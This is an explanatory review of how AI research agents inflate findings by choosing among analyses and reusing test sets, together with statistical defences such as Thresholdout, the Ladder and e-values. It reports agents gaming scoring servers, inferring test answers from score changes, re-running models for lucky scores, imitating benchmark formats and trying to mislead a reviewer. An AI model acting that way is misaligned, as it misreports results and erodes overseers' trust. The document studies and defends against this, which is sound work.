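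The warnings appeared only in the text, though. Most of the agents calculated a correction for the many tests they had run, but none of them submitted the corrected p-value as their finding. If a leaderboard or another agent uses only the submitted p-value, Opus's disclaimer is lost and its false findings look just like Luna's.

Luna might behave differently on artificial data than on real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also gave it real data from three published economics experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in two of them and invented a treatment in the third, so there was again no effect to find. Luna reported a significant result on 99 of 102 data sets.

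They then made the employment programme raise employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, which in turn affected hours, earnings and training. Luna now reported a significant result every time. It had also done so 98% of the time when the programme had no effect, so a significant result from Luna is almost no evidence that the programme works. A test of employment fixed in advance was significant 79% of the time when the programme worked, and would be significant about 5% of the time if it didn't. In 12 of 99 runs, Luna chose an outcome that the programme had not changed.

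The analyses themselves were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished programs from this experiment on thousands of new data sets. The programs found a significant effect 68% of the time when the effect was present and about 4% to 6% of the time when it was absent. The p-values were misleading only on the data that the agent had looked through before choosing its analysis.

### Agents that did not select, and one that tried not to

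In real data, nobody knows which effects are zero, so counting false findings is impossible. Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent many times on random parts of the data and checked whether it chose its original analysis more often when that analysis gave a small p-value. They expressed this comparison as a ratio, where 1 means that the p-value made no difference to the choice.

They tried this on a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, which the economists Card and Krueger used to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. The agents had to use a standard before-and-after comparison of two states and report the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. Luna's ratio was 1.72 and Sol's was 1.98. Sonnet 5.5's was 1.00, as it chose the same analysis in about 90% of its reruns whether or not the result looked good. In 97% of the reruns it declined to lead with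 the most compelling result, and on the full data it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in about a fifth of its reruns, so it may have reproduced the published analysis from memory. But the ratio was still 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. Sonnet does select results on other data, since it led with a false finding on 74 of the 100 artificial data sets. The minimum-wage task may have led to less selection because it has a conventional analysis, whereas the employment trial offered 18 results and no reason to prefer any of them. Luna selected in both tasks, but far more strongly in the trial, where its median ratio was about 19.

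Luna's work on the immigration data shows that good intentions stated in a log are weak evidence of how an agent will choose its analysis. The prompt came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding" in a policy brief. Luna first limited itself to six questions about welfare. After the first regression, it noted that it was running the other five for breadth and that this was "not a result-driven decision". It then chose the question on support for the unemployed because that question had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.012.

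In the reruns, Luna chose that analysis 15.8% of the time when its p-value was at least as small as the original (2.42 times the overall rate), and 6.4% of the time otherwise. The finding also went against the think tank's politics, and Luna arrived at the same analysis about as often with an anti-immigration client (11 of 20 runs) as with the think tank (13 of 20). Luna's choice therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the strength of the result and little on the client's opinion.

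Luna also selected results when told to. In a further test, Gunsilius and colleagues instructed it to report a named model if the result was significant in the direction the client wanted, and otherwise to report the most favourable alternative from a menu of 108. It followed the rule exactly in every rerun.

### What carries over to alignment research

None of these agents was doing alignment research, and the experiments differ too much for any single rate to carry over to it. The effect of the type of request probably does carry over. The newer agents ignored the beliefs they were assigned in the immigration experiment, but all four of those tested on the employment trial selected heavily when asked for a finding. People who run an alignment program usually want a method that works or a test that exposes misbehaviour, which is much closer to asking for a compelling finding than to assigning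 a belief.

How much freedom a task leaves the agent also matters. For a typical question, such as whether a training method makes a model more honest, the agent must choose the benchmark, the prompts, how strongly to train, which saved version of the model to use and how to grade answers. That resembles the employment trial more than the minimum-wage task. Miao and colleagues expect their results to extend to evaluations of AI models, where the choice of benchmarks can change the conclusion. Narrowing the task should help, but a gap remained after they fixed the quantity to be estimated, which suggests that narrowing won't be enough by itself.

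The biggest difference is in the supply of data. A social scientist can't rerun the 1996 survey, but an agent testing a safety method can often collect a thousand new answers from the model within minutes and use them to recheck its result. If an agent has picked a useless method because it looked best among a hundred, the method has a 5% chance of passing one new test and a 0.25% chance of passing two in a row.

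But when new data is easy to generate, it is also easier to keep trying. If the agent can dismiss a failed test by blaming an unlucky seed or odd prompts, and then run another, the useless method has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Each excuse might sound reasonable, as the choice between stock and flow did. New data therefore protects a program only if the agent can't decide which tests count after seeing the results.

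The agents in the immigration experiments could only choose among the columns of a file. An agent that generates its own data also chooses what the data look like, because it writes the test prompts, picks the model that answers them and decides which answers to discard as malformed. In Vaccaro's anchoring experiments, such choices were enough to turn a strongly positive effect into a strongly negative one.

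A published rate for one model is a poor guide to the next. The effect of assigned beliefs disappeared between two versions of Claude Sonnet, and Gunsilius and colleagues cite an analysis by Queen and Zou that found most findings about language models fade or vanish within 15 months. A program would do better to measure its own agents. It could, for instance, ask them to compare a model with an identical copy of itself and count how often they report an improvement. At $1.68 a run, a hundred such trials would cost $168, though experiments that involve training would cost far more. The trials would have to look genuine. When Gunsilius and colleagues first gave agents reduced data sets, some noticed that the sizes didn't match the documentation and spent part of the analysis trying to work out why.

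## What happens when agents are scored repeatedly on the same test

Collecting new data for every attempt is often too expensive, so automated programs usually score every method on one fixed test. The first score is right on average if the agent chose its method without knowing anything about the test. But the agent then uses that score to decide whether to keep the method and what to try next, so its later methods depend on the test. Later scores tend to be too high, partly because picking the best of many scores favors lucky ones and partly because the agent learns something about the test from each score.

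### The best of many methods

Suppose an agent trains 150 methods, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each of them on 1,000 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 150 will on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The top method on the leaderboard will therefore score about 54%, although it is no better than the others.

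| Methods tried | Expected luck of the winner, in standard errors | On 1,000 questions | On 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 3.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 150 | 2.6 | 4.2 points | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.1 points | 11.5 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, and the length of the test matters more.

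These figures assume that the chance errors in the 150 scores are independent, which is rarely true. All the methods answer the same questions, and later methods usually copy parts of earlier ones, so they tend to get the same questions right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected luck on 1,000 questions falls from about 4 points to about 2. Real differences between methods also reduce the expected luck, because the winner is then chosen partly on merit. If the true accuracies vary as much as the chance errors do, the winner will score about 6 points above the average method, and about half of that lead will be real. The leaderboard alone doesn't show how much of a lead is luck, but scoring the winner once on new questions gives an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy.

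### How scores leak information about the test

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how much an entrant can learn from scores alone. It studied competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose an entrant submits 200 sets of coin-flip answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets score above 50%, and those average about 51.3%. The entrant then takes a majority vote of those sets on each question. The small advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 60%, though they would score 50% on new questions. The best single set of the 200 would have reached only about 54%, so most of the inflation comes from using the scores to build the next submission.

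An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a coin-flip label. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the same direction in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier can beat 50% on new data of this kind. The held-out data was no longer an independent check because the analyst had used it to choose the variables.

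Dwork and colleagues also give a general limit on the risk of being misled by test data. Suppose an analysis fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly misled. If the analyst chooses the analysis after learning k bits of information about the data, that chance can be up to 2^k times as large. A score on 1,000 questions takes one of 1,001 values, so it conveys at most about ten bits. One score therefore raises the limit to about one in a thousand, and a second removes the guarantee. This is a worst case that ordinary research comes nowhere near, but it suggests reducing the risk by telling the agent less about the test data.

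### Anthropic's weak-to-strong program

Anthropic's team of nine Claude agents worked under nearly the opposite policy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked the agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). The task stands in for a future problem in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

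The measure was "performance gap recovered":

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

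The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to guide choices during development. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, used the one that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out some test answers from changes in the score. On the mathematics and coding tasks, they found patterns in the data that revealed correct answers without any help from the weak teacher.

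None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Only very strict caps on submissions, such as about ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed the behaviour. Looser caps hardly helped, because the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

The best-of-many effect alone probably can't explain the gap between 0.23 and 0.97. If the teacher and the ceiling were 20 points apart, for example, a lucky gain of 4 points would add 0.2. But leaks and selected seeds can add more, and the human baseline didn't go through a comparable search. The tests on other data are therefore better evidence than the headline result. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, re-tuning only their settings. The top-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, apparently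 because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had previously recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they were at fault, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences. They may be right, but the method still has no demonstrated benefit at that scale.

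Wen and colleagues included test questions from different sources or of greater difficulty so that a narrow trick would fail. But on mathematics and coding, the methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on these questions too. The researchers concluded that future work should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### The August 2026 program

Chen and colleagues followed much of that advice in a larger project. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking, and paired each with a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, each a training program that had to finish in about 30 minutes on one processor.

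The evaluation had three stages:

1. The agents hill-climbed on three to five benchmarks per failure. The score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 80% and 0% would score zero, so agents couldn't win by improving on one benchmark alone.
2. A held-out benchmark measured the same failure in a different setting. The agents never saw it, but the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
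3. The chosen method went through Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents adversarial conversations with the model under test and a judge rates its behaviour. The researchers made no selection on these results.

The design repaired several flaws of the weak-to-strong program:

| | Weak-to-strong program | August program |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent submits | Predictions for each test item | A trained model |
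| What guides the search | One test set per task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| What supports the headline | The same test set, plus transfer tests | A hidden benchmark and a separate audit |
| Checks on shortcuts | Patches as problems appeared | Code review before training and a scan of the logs afterwards |

Because the agents submitted a model instead of predictions, they could not change one answer at a time and watch the score. They also had to write a final description of each method before seeing its result. But they still received precise scores on each hill-climbing benchmark after every attempt, and the winner was the highest scorer among many.

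On the hill-climbing benchmarks, the share of the gap closed by the winning methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' number is "biased upwards" when they compare such figures with human proposals, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so each gave quite noisy scores, although combining several benchmarks reduces the noise somewhat.

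Comparisons with people also depend on which results are selected. According to Anthropic's summary of the program, the best method from each agent run closed 85% of the deception gap on average, while all the proposals from six human researchers averaged 20%. In the summary's comparison of the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agents lead by only about 20%. The human researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

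The held-out results are much stronger evidence that the methods have some effect. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the hill-climbing leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If these methods had no effect, that would happen in about one in a thousand research programs. The researchers chose these ten methods without using the hidden scores, so the calculation needs no correction for selection. They did use the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri, which biases the chosen methods' hidden scores slightly upward. Picking the best of three equally good methods adds about 0.85 standard errors, far less than picking the best of 150. In the Petri tests, models trained with the chosen methods were rated safer than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation.

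### Re-runs, weak gates and the production checkpoint

An AI monitor and a second review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had re-run the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

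The low count is reassuring about deliberate cheating, but it is little help in judging how much the scores depended on luck. An agent can make a trivial change and try again without breaking the rules, which gives it nearly the same extra chance as re-running an unchanged model, which is forbidden. Agents had plenty of such chances, since 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one basic training approach.

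The check on general capability was also weak, because a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues wanted to reject methods that made a model safer by making it less able, so they tested each model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tasks that require following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. The intervals were wide because each test had so few questions.

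Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop passed the gate, but a drop in all ten is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for some of the failures sharing a base model. A drop of about nine or ten points would be significant if the difference were tested directly, instead of by checking whether two intervals overlap. The gate therefore rules out a collapse in capability, as Chen and colleagues say, but it can't show that capability is unchanged.

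Agents can also optimize against a pass/fail gate. In two longer runs on larger models, agents submitted hundreds of trained versions, and the researchers rejected any that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original model. In each run, the highest-scoring submission that passed did so by 0.001 or less on a ten-point scale. Among hundreds of attempts near a limit, some will pass because of measurement error, so the winning submission needs a fresh test on both the gate and the score.

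In the program's most ambitious experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of a more capable production model, Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

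The agent optimized for the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent final audit. The 65% is the best result of the agent's search, and the 72% did not come from that search, so the true gap between the models may be more than seven points. The audit also covered only the ten failures, while production training has to address many others. The result shows that an agent can improve a strong model's audit score quickly and with little data, but measuring how much safer the model became would require a different audit.

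### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult the same held-out data many times. It works as follows:

1. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the procedure.
2. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain classifier is. The procedure computes the answer on both sets.
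3. If the two answers are close, the procedure returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agrees.
4. If they are far apart, the procedure returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a classifier scores 70% in training and 69% on the held-out data, the analyst sees 70%. If the held-out score is 58%, the analyst sees something near 58% and uses up one unit of budget. A little noise in the threshold itself keeps the analyst from learning its exact value. In the simulation with random labels, this procedure prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 variables that actually predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

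In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as the main limit, because the number of bad hypotheses the procedure can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. An agent that hill-climbs may overfit often and reach this limit early.

The proof's sample-size requirement is also very conservative. A program that wanted to answer 150 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would need about 14 million held-out examples for the theorem to apply. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't intended for direct use, and their simulation worked with looser settings and 10,000 examples. A program that used similar settings and as few examples would be relying on experience with the procedure instead of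 a guarantee.

Alignment benchmarks often have no matching training set, but the proof allows the first estimate to come from any other source. For example, an agent could predict its score from prompts it had written itself, and the procedure would reveal the held-out score only when the prediction was badly wrong.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's procedure is simpler, because it protects only the best score on a leaderboard:

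1. The leaderboard shows the best score so far.
2. The organiser scores each new submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the best by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again.

The Ladder updates a leaderboard's best score only when a submission beats it by a set step. If the step is 2 points and the best score starts at 50%, it can change at most 25 times, however many submissions arrive. An entrant who makes a tiny gain, or re-runs a model and gets slightly lucky, learns only that the submission didn't clear the step. With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the error bound by about 1.3 for the Ladder and by ten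 for an ordinary leaderboard.

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission with the best one so far, question by question, and accepts an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference. If two methods differ in correctness on 100 of 1,000 questions, the new one has to be about 1 percentage point better. They call this a rule of thumb because it doesn't correct for repeated tests. It still withstood the coin-flip attack on 4,000 labels, which strongly biased an ordinary leaderboard. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

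*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A team of nine agents that share a forum but each have their own Ladder is effectively one entrant with nine accounts. Giving the team a single Ladder avoids the need for extra test examples.

The drawback of the Ladder is that most attempts in a run would return no new score, so an agent couldn't tell a near miss from a complete failure or see which benchmark a method did poorly on. A reasonable compromise is to give agents full scores on development data and use the Ladder for a separate test. Neither procedure helps when an agent finds a shortcut that works throughout a benchmark, because the method's high score on that benchmark is then accurate.

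### Does the human record carry over?

Reusing tests has done less damage than the theory might suggest. The clearest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers tuned models against the same public test sets for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new test for a well-known collection of small photographs, built to resemble the original test, and finds that tuning on the original had not led to overfitting.

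*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the work to a larger collection. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new tests, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If overfitting were the cause, the most recent and most heavily tuned models should have lost their lead. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

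*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared the public leaderboard, which teams could consult repeatedly, with a final ranking on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One possible reason, suggested earlier by Blum and Hardt, is that someone who uses the test only to check whether a new method scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

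Some of this probably carries over to agents. In the August program, the leading methods all improved on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which wouldn't happen if the gains were mostly luck. But there are several reasons to expect agents to do worse than people did.

The August program typically used much smaller tests than those for the two image collections. The standard image test sets have 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, so the standard error near 50% accuracy is 0.5 points or less. On the program's typical benchmark of 200 questions, it is about 3.5 points, so a search can gain much more from luck. Agents also search faster. The 1,785 Kaggle submissions came from 200 teams, about nine per team, whereas a team of five agents scored about 150 methods in two days. The agents in the weak-to-strong program also used the scores to extract information, not only to check whether they had improved,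 and this is the behaviour that the worst-case theory describes.

The rankings may be less stable too. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different places on the deception leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the winner was not measurably safer than the middling method. For prompt injection, a middling method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1, against 8.7 for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, that small models with short training may have reached their limit, or that returns diminish steadily. Luck among the top-ranked methods would produce the same pattern, and four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

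The image studies could show whether models had adapted to particular pictures, but they were not designed to detect overfitting to a type of test, because their new pictures came from the same process as the old ones. Chen and colleagues looked for this second kind of overfitting by giving three teams of agents only one jailbreak benchmark each. The teams scored 453 methods in total and made large gains on their own benchmarks. On the measures they hadn't seen, the average change for each team's winning method was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

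A single hidden benchmark may not reveal this. In a similar experiment on prompt injection, a team that optimised for one benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. The winning method closed only 2% on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another, but it closed 69% on the benchmark that the main program used as its held-out test. If the researchers had checked only that held-out benchmark, the method would have seemed to generalise very well.

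To check this directly, researchers could use the original procedure to write a second set of questions for each hill-climbing benchmark, then score the ten winners and a random sample of the 1,601 methods on it. If the winners' scores dropped much more than the sample's, the difference would measure how much of their lead came from luck and leaks. Re-training 100 of the methods would take about 50 hours on one processor, or less if the program had kept the trained models.

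## Correcting for the number of analyses tried

Testing a winner on new questions gives a fair estimate of its quality, but a program can rarely do this for every claim in a log of hundreds. The usual alternative is to require stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests. The classic corrections require a finished list of p-values. Research agents seldom produce one, because they keep adding tests and choose many of them after looking at the data, so correcting their logs also requires other methods.

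### Three corrections for a finished list

Suppose an agent compares ten new training methods with the old one and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 and five above 0.2. With a threshold of 0.05 and no correction, it would accept five of the methods as real improvements.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the agent accepts two methods.

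Holm's method, published in 1979, is slightly more lenient:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit and accept only the results before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, published in 1995, starts from the other end:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
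2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of k × 0.05/10.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accept it along with every smaller one.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
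| Five above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |
| **Accepted** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

Holm's method stops at 0.012, so it accepts no more results than Bonferroni here. If that p-value had been 0.006, Holm's method would have accepted it and Bonferroni would not. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts all five because the largest of them, 0.024, is just within its limit. It would still accept all five if the third p-value were 0.016, which is above the limit of 0.015 for that position.

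Bonferroni and Holm both keep the familywise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. With ten tests, Bonferroni limits each one to a 0.5% chance of a false positive, and these chances can't add up to more than 5%. Holm never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%. Ten useless methods would produce an average of 0.25 p-values at or below 0.025. The agent found five p-values that low, and 0.25 is 5% of five. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli published a version in 2001 that works under any dependence. It divides every limit in this example by about 2.9, so only one method would pass.

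Controlling the familywise error rate makes sense when a single false positive could do damage, for example when a result goes straight into a safety assessment. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a shortlist for further experiments, where one false positive in twenty wastes little effort. This rate is controlled only for the list as a whole, so the guarantee no longer applies if someone reports only the three most surprising results.

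Both kinds of correction miss real effects. In the 200-hypothesis run described earlier, with 20 true hypotheses and a power of 0.8, the approximate results would be as follows, assuming that all the true effects are equally large and the errors follow a normal distribution:

| Rule | True effects accepted | False positives expected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 9 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4 | 0.05 |
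| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 10 | 1 |

Larger experiments can make up for the loss. With about 2.6 times as much data per test as without correction, tests using the Bonferroni correction would again detect 16 of the 20 true effects. With 2,000 hypotheses instead of 200, each test would need about 3.3 times as much. Because the required sample grows slowly with the number of tests, an agent that can easily generate data can use a strict correction and still find most of the true effects.

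### A log that keeps growing

All three methods need the total number of tests, which a program that is still running doesn't yet have. A p-value of 0.0008 passes Bonferroni's limit after 50 tests but fails it after 500, so the agent could report a result and later have to withdraw it because it had since tested unrelated ideas. It's also unclear whether the family of tests should include one agent's tests, a whole team's, or every test the developer has ever run on that benchmark.

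Statisticians call this online testing. Hypotheses arrive one at a time, and the researcher has to decide on each before seeing the next. The simplest solution is to divide the 5% in advance among all the tests that could ever happen. As *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) explains, any sequence of thresholds works if its sum never exceeds 0.05. One option is to make the thresholds proportional to 1/t², where t is the number of the test:

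threshold for test t = 0.05 × 6/(π²t²) ≈ 0.0304/t²

The factor 6/π² makes the infinite series add up to 0.05, so the familywise error rate stays at or below 5% however long the run lasts. But the thresholds shrink fast, from 0.03 for the first test to 0.0003 for the tenth and 0.000003 for the hundredth. If the ten p-values above arrive in the order listed, the agent accepts two. If they arrive in reverse order, it accepts none, because even 0.001 is above the threshold for the tenth test.

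Foster and Stine's alpha-investing (2008) lets discoveries replenish the budget. The agent starts with a small amount of "wealth", at most 0.05. A failed test at threshold a reduces this wealth by a/(1 − a), and each discovery adds up to 0.05. Suppose the agent starts with 0.05, sets each threshold so that a failure would halve its wealth, and gains 0.05 per discovery. Its first threshold is 0.024. If it tests the ten p-values in the listed order, its wealth reaches 0.25 after four discoveries and its threshold rises to 0.11, so it counts all five small p-values as discoveries. In reverse order, the five failures come first and leave it with less than 0.002, so it makes no discoveries.

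Alpha-investing therefore rewards an agent for testing its best ideas first. It also lets an agent that has made several easy discoveries run a careless test later at a threshold more lenient than 0.05. A program could prevent that by capping the threshold.

The original method controls a modified false discovery rate, roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. This can differ from the usual false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) gives what is, to its authors' knowledge, the first online method guaranteed to control the usual rate. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) extends such guarantees to a broad class of alpha-investing rules.

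A later rule called SAFFRON also estimates how many of the tested ideas were useless. About half of useless ideas give p-values above 0.5, while real effects rarely do. A log with few large p-values therefore probably contains many real effects, so the rule can be more lenient. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON in an automated search for unintended changes in a model's behaviour, because the search keeps a running summary of the effects it has confirmed.

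A team of agents can share one budget. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes a similar arrangement in which the managers of a public database set the threshold for each research group's next test. An alignment program's scoring server could do the same for each agent. If each of nine agents had its own 5% budget instead, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 37%.

### E-values and continuous monitoring

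Online rules set the threshold for each test, but they require valid p-values. If an agent checks a p-value after every new observation and stops once it is low enough, that p-value is no longer valid. E-values stay valid even when the agent stops this way.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is no real effect) is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, describes it as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. If a gambler who started with $1 now has $20, either the gambler was lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

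The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a specific alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. In the earlier example, an agent trains an old and a new method side by side. If the new method is no better, it wins half the pairs on average. Suppose the agent bets that it wins 70%. Each win then multiplies the agent's money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each loss by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the new method is no better, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the game is fair.

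By Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler's money in a fair game ever reaches 1/a times the starting amount is at most a, however long the game goes on. The agent can therefore check after every pair and claim an improvement as soon as it has $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, and that researchers may "stop when your boss tells you to".

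Nine straight wins would bring the agent to $20.66 and end the test. If it loses one of the first nine pairs but wins the other nine of the first ten, it has only $12.40, although the ordinary p-value for nine wins out of ten is about 1%. Two more wins would take it past $20. If the new method's true win rate is 70%, the agent needs about 38 pairs on average, close to the 40 that gave a planned test 81% power.

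The choice of bet matters, though. If the new method wins only 55% of pairs, it is better than the old one, but an agent that bets as if it wins 70% will lose money in the long run and probably never reach $20. A fixed limit is also somewhat higher than necessary in short experiments. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a researcher who commits to a maximum length can use a limit below $20, but loses the guarantee if the experiment runs longer.

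An agent can multiply e-values from successive experiments, even when it ran the later experiment because the earlier one looked promising. Standard ways of combining p-values don't allow this. But the agent must include every experiment, because if it drops those with e-values below 1, the product is no longer a valid e-value.

### E-values for many hypotheses

Continuous monitoring solves the problem of when to stop, but an agent that runs a separate game for each of 100 useless methods can still expect some to reach $20. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called e-BH, corrects for the number of methods tested. With ten hypotheses and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, an agent can accept one result if its e-value is at least 200, two if both are at least 100, or five if all are at least 40. Unlike the p-value version, e-BH guarantees this limit under any dependence between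 tests.

This protection can make methods hard to accept. A standard formula turns a p-value into an e-value, using a setting that the researcher must choose in advance. In the example, no setting would let basic e-BH accept any of the ten methods, since even a p-value of 0.001 gives an e-value of at most 53.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested e-BH on a task close to alignment research. AI agents looked for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the prompts that make an image generator draw too many cats of one colour. The researchers tested each reported pattern again with 100 new queries to estimate how many were false.

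Without a statistical check, the agents' false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%. One investigator adapted its queries and kept a research log, but it too used its own judgement to decide what counted as a discovery. Madras and colleagues then gave each agent half its queries for exploration and saved the other half for testing the patterns it proposed. Applying e-BH to the new data lowered the average false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries.

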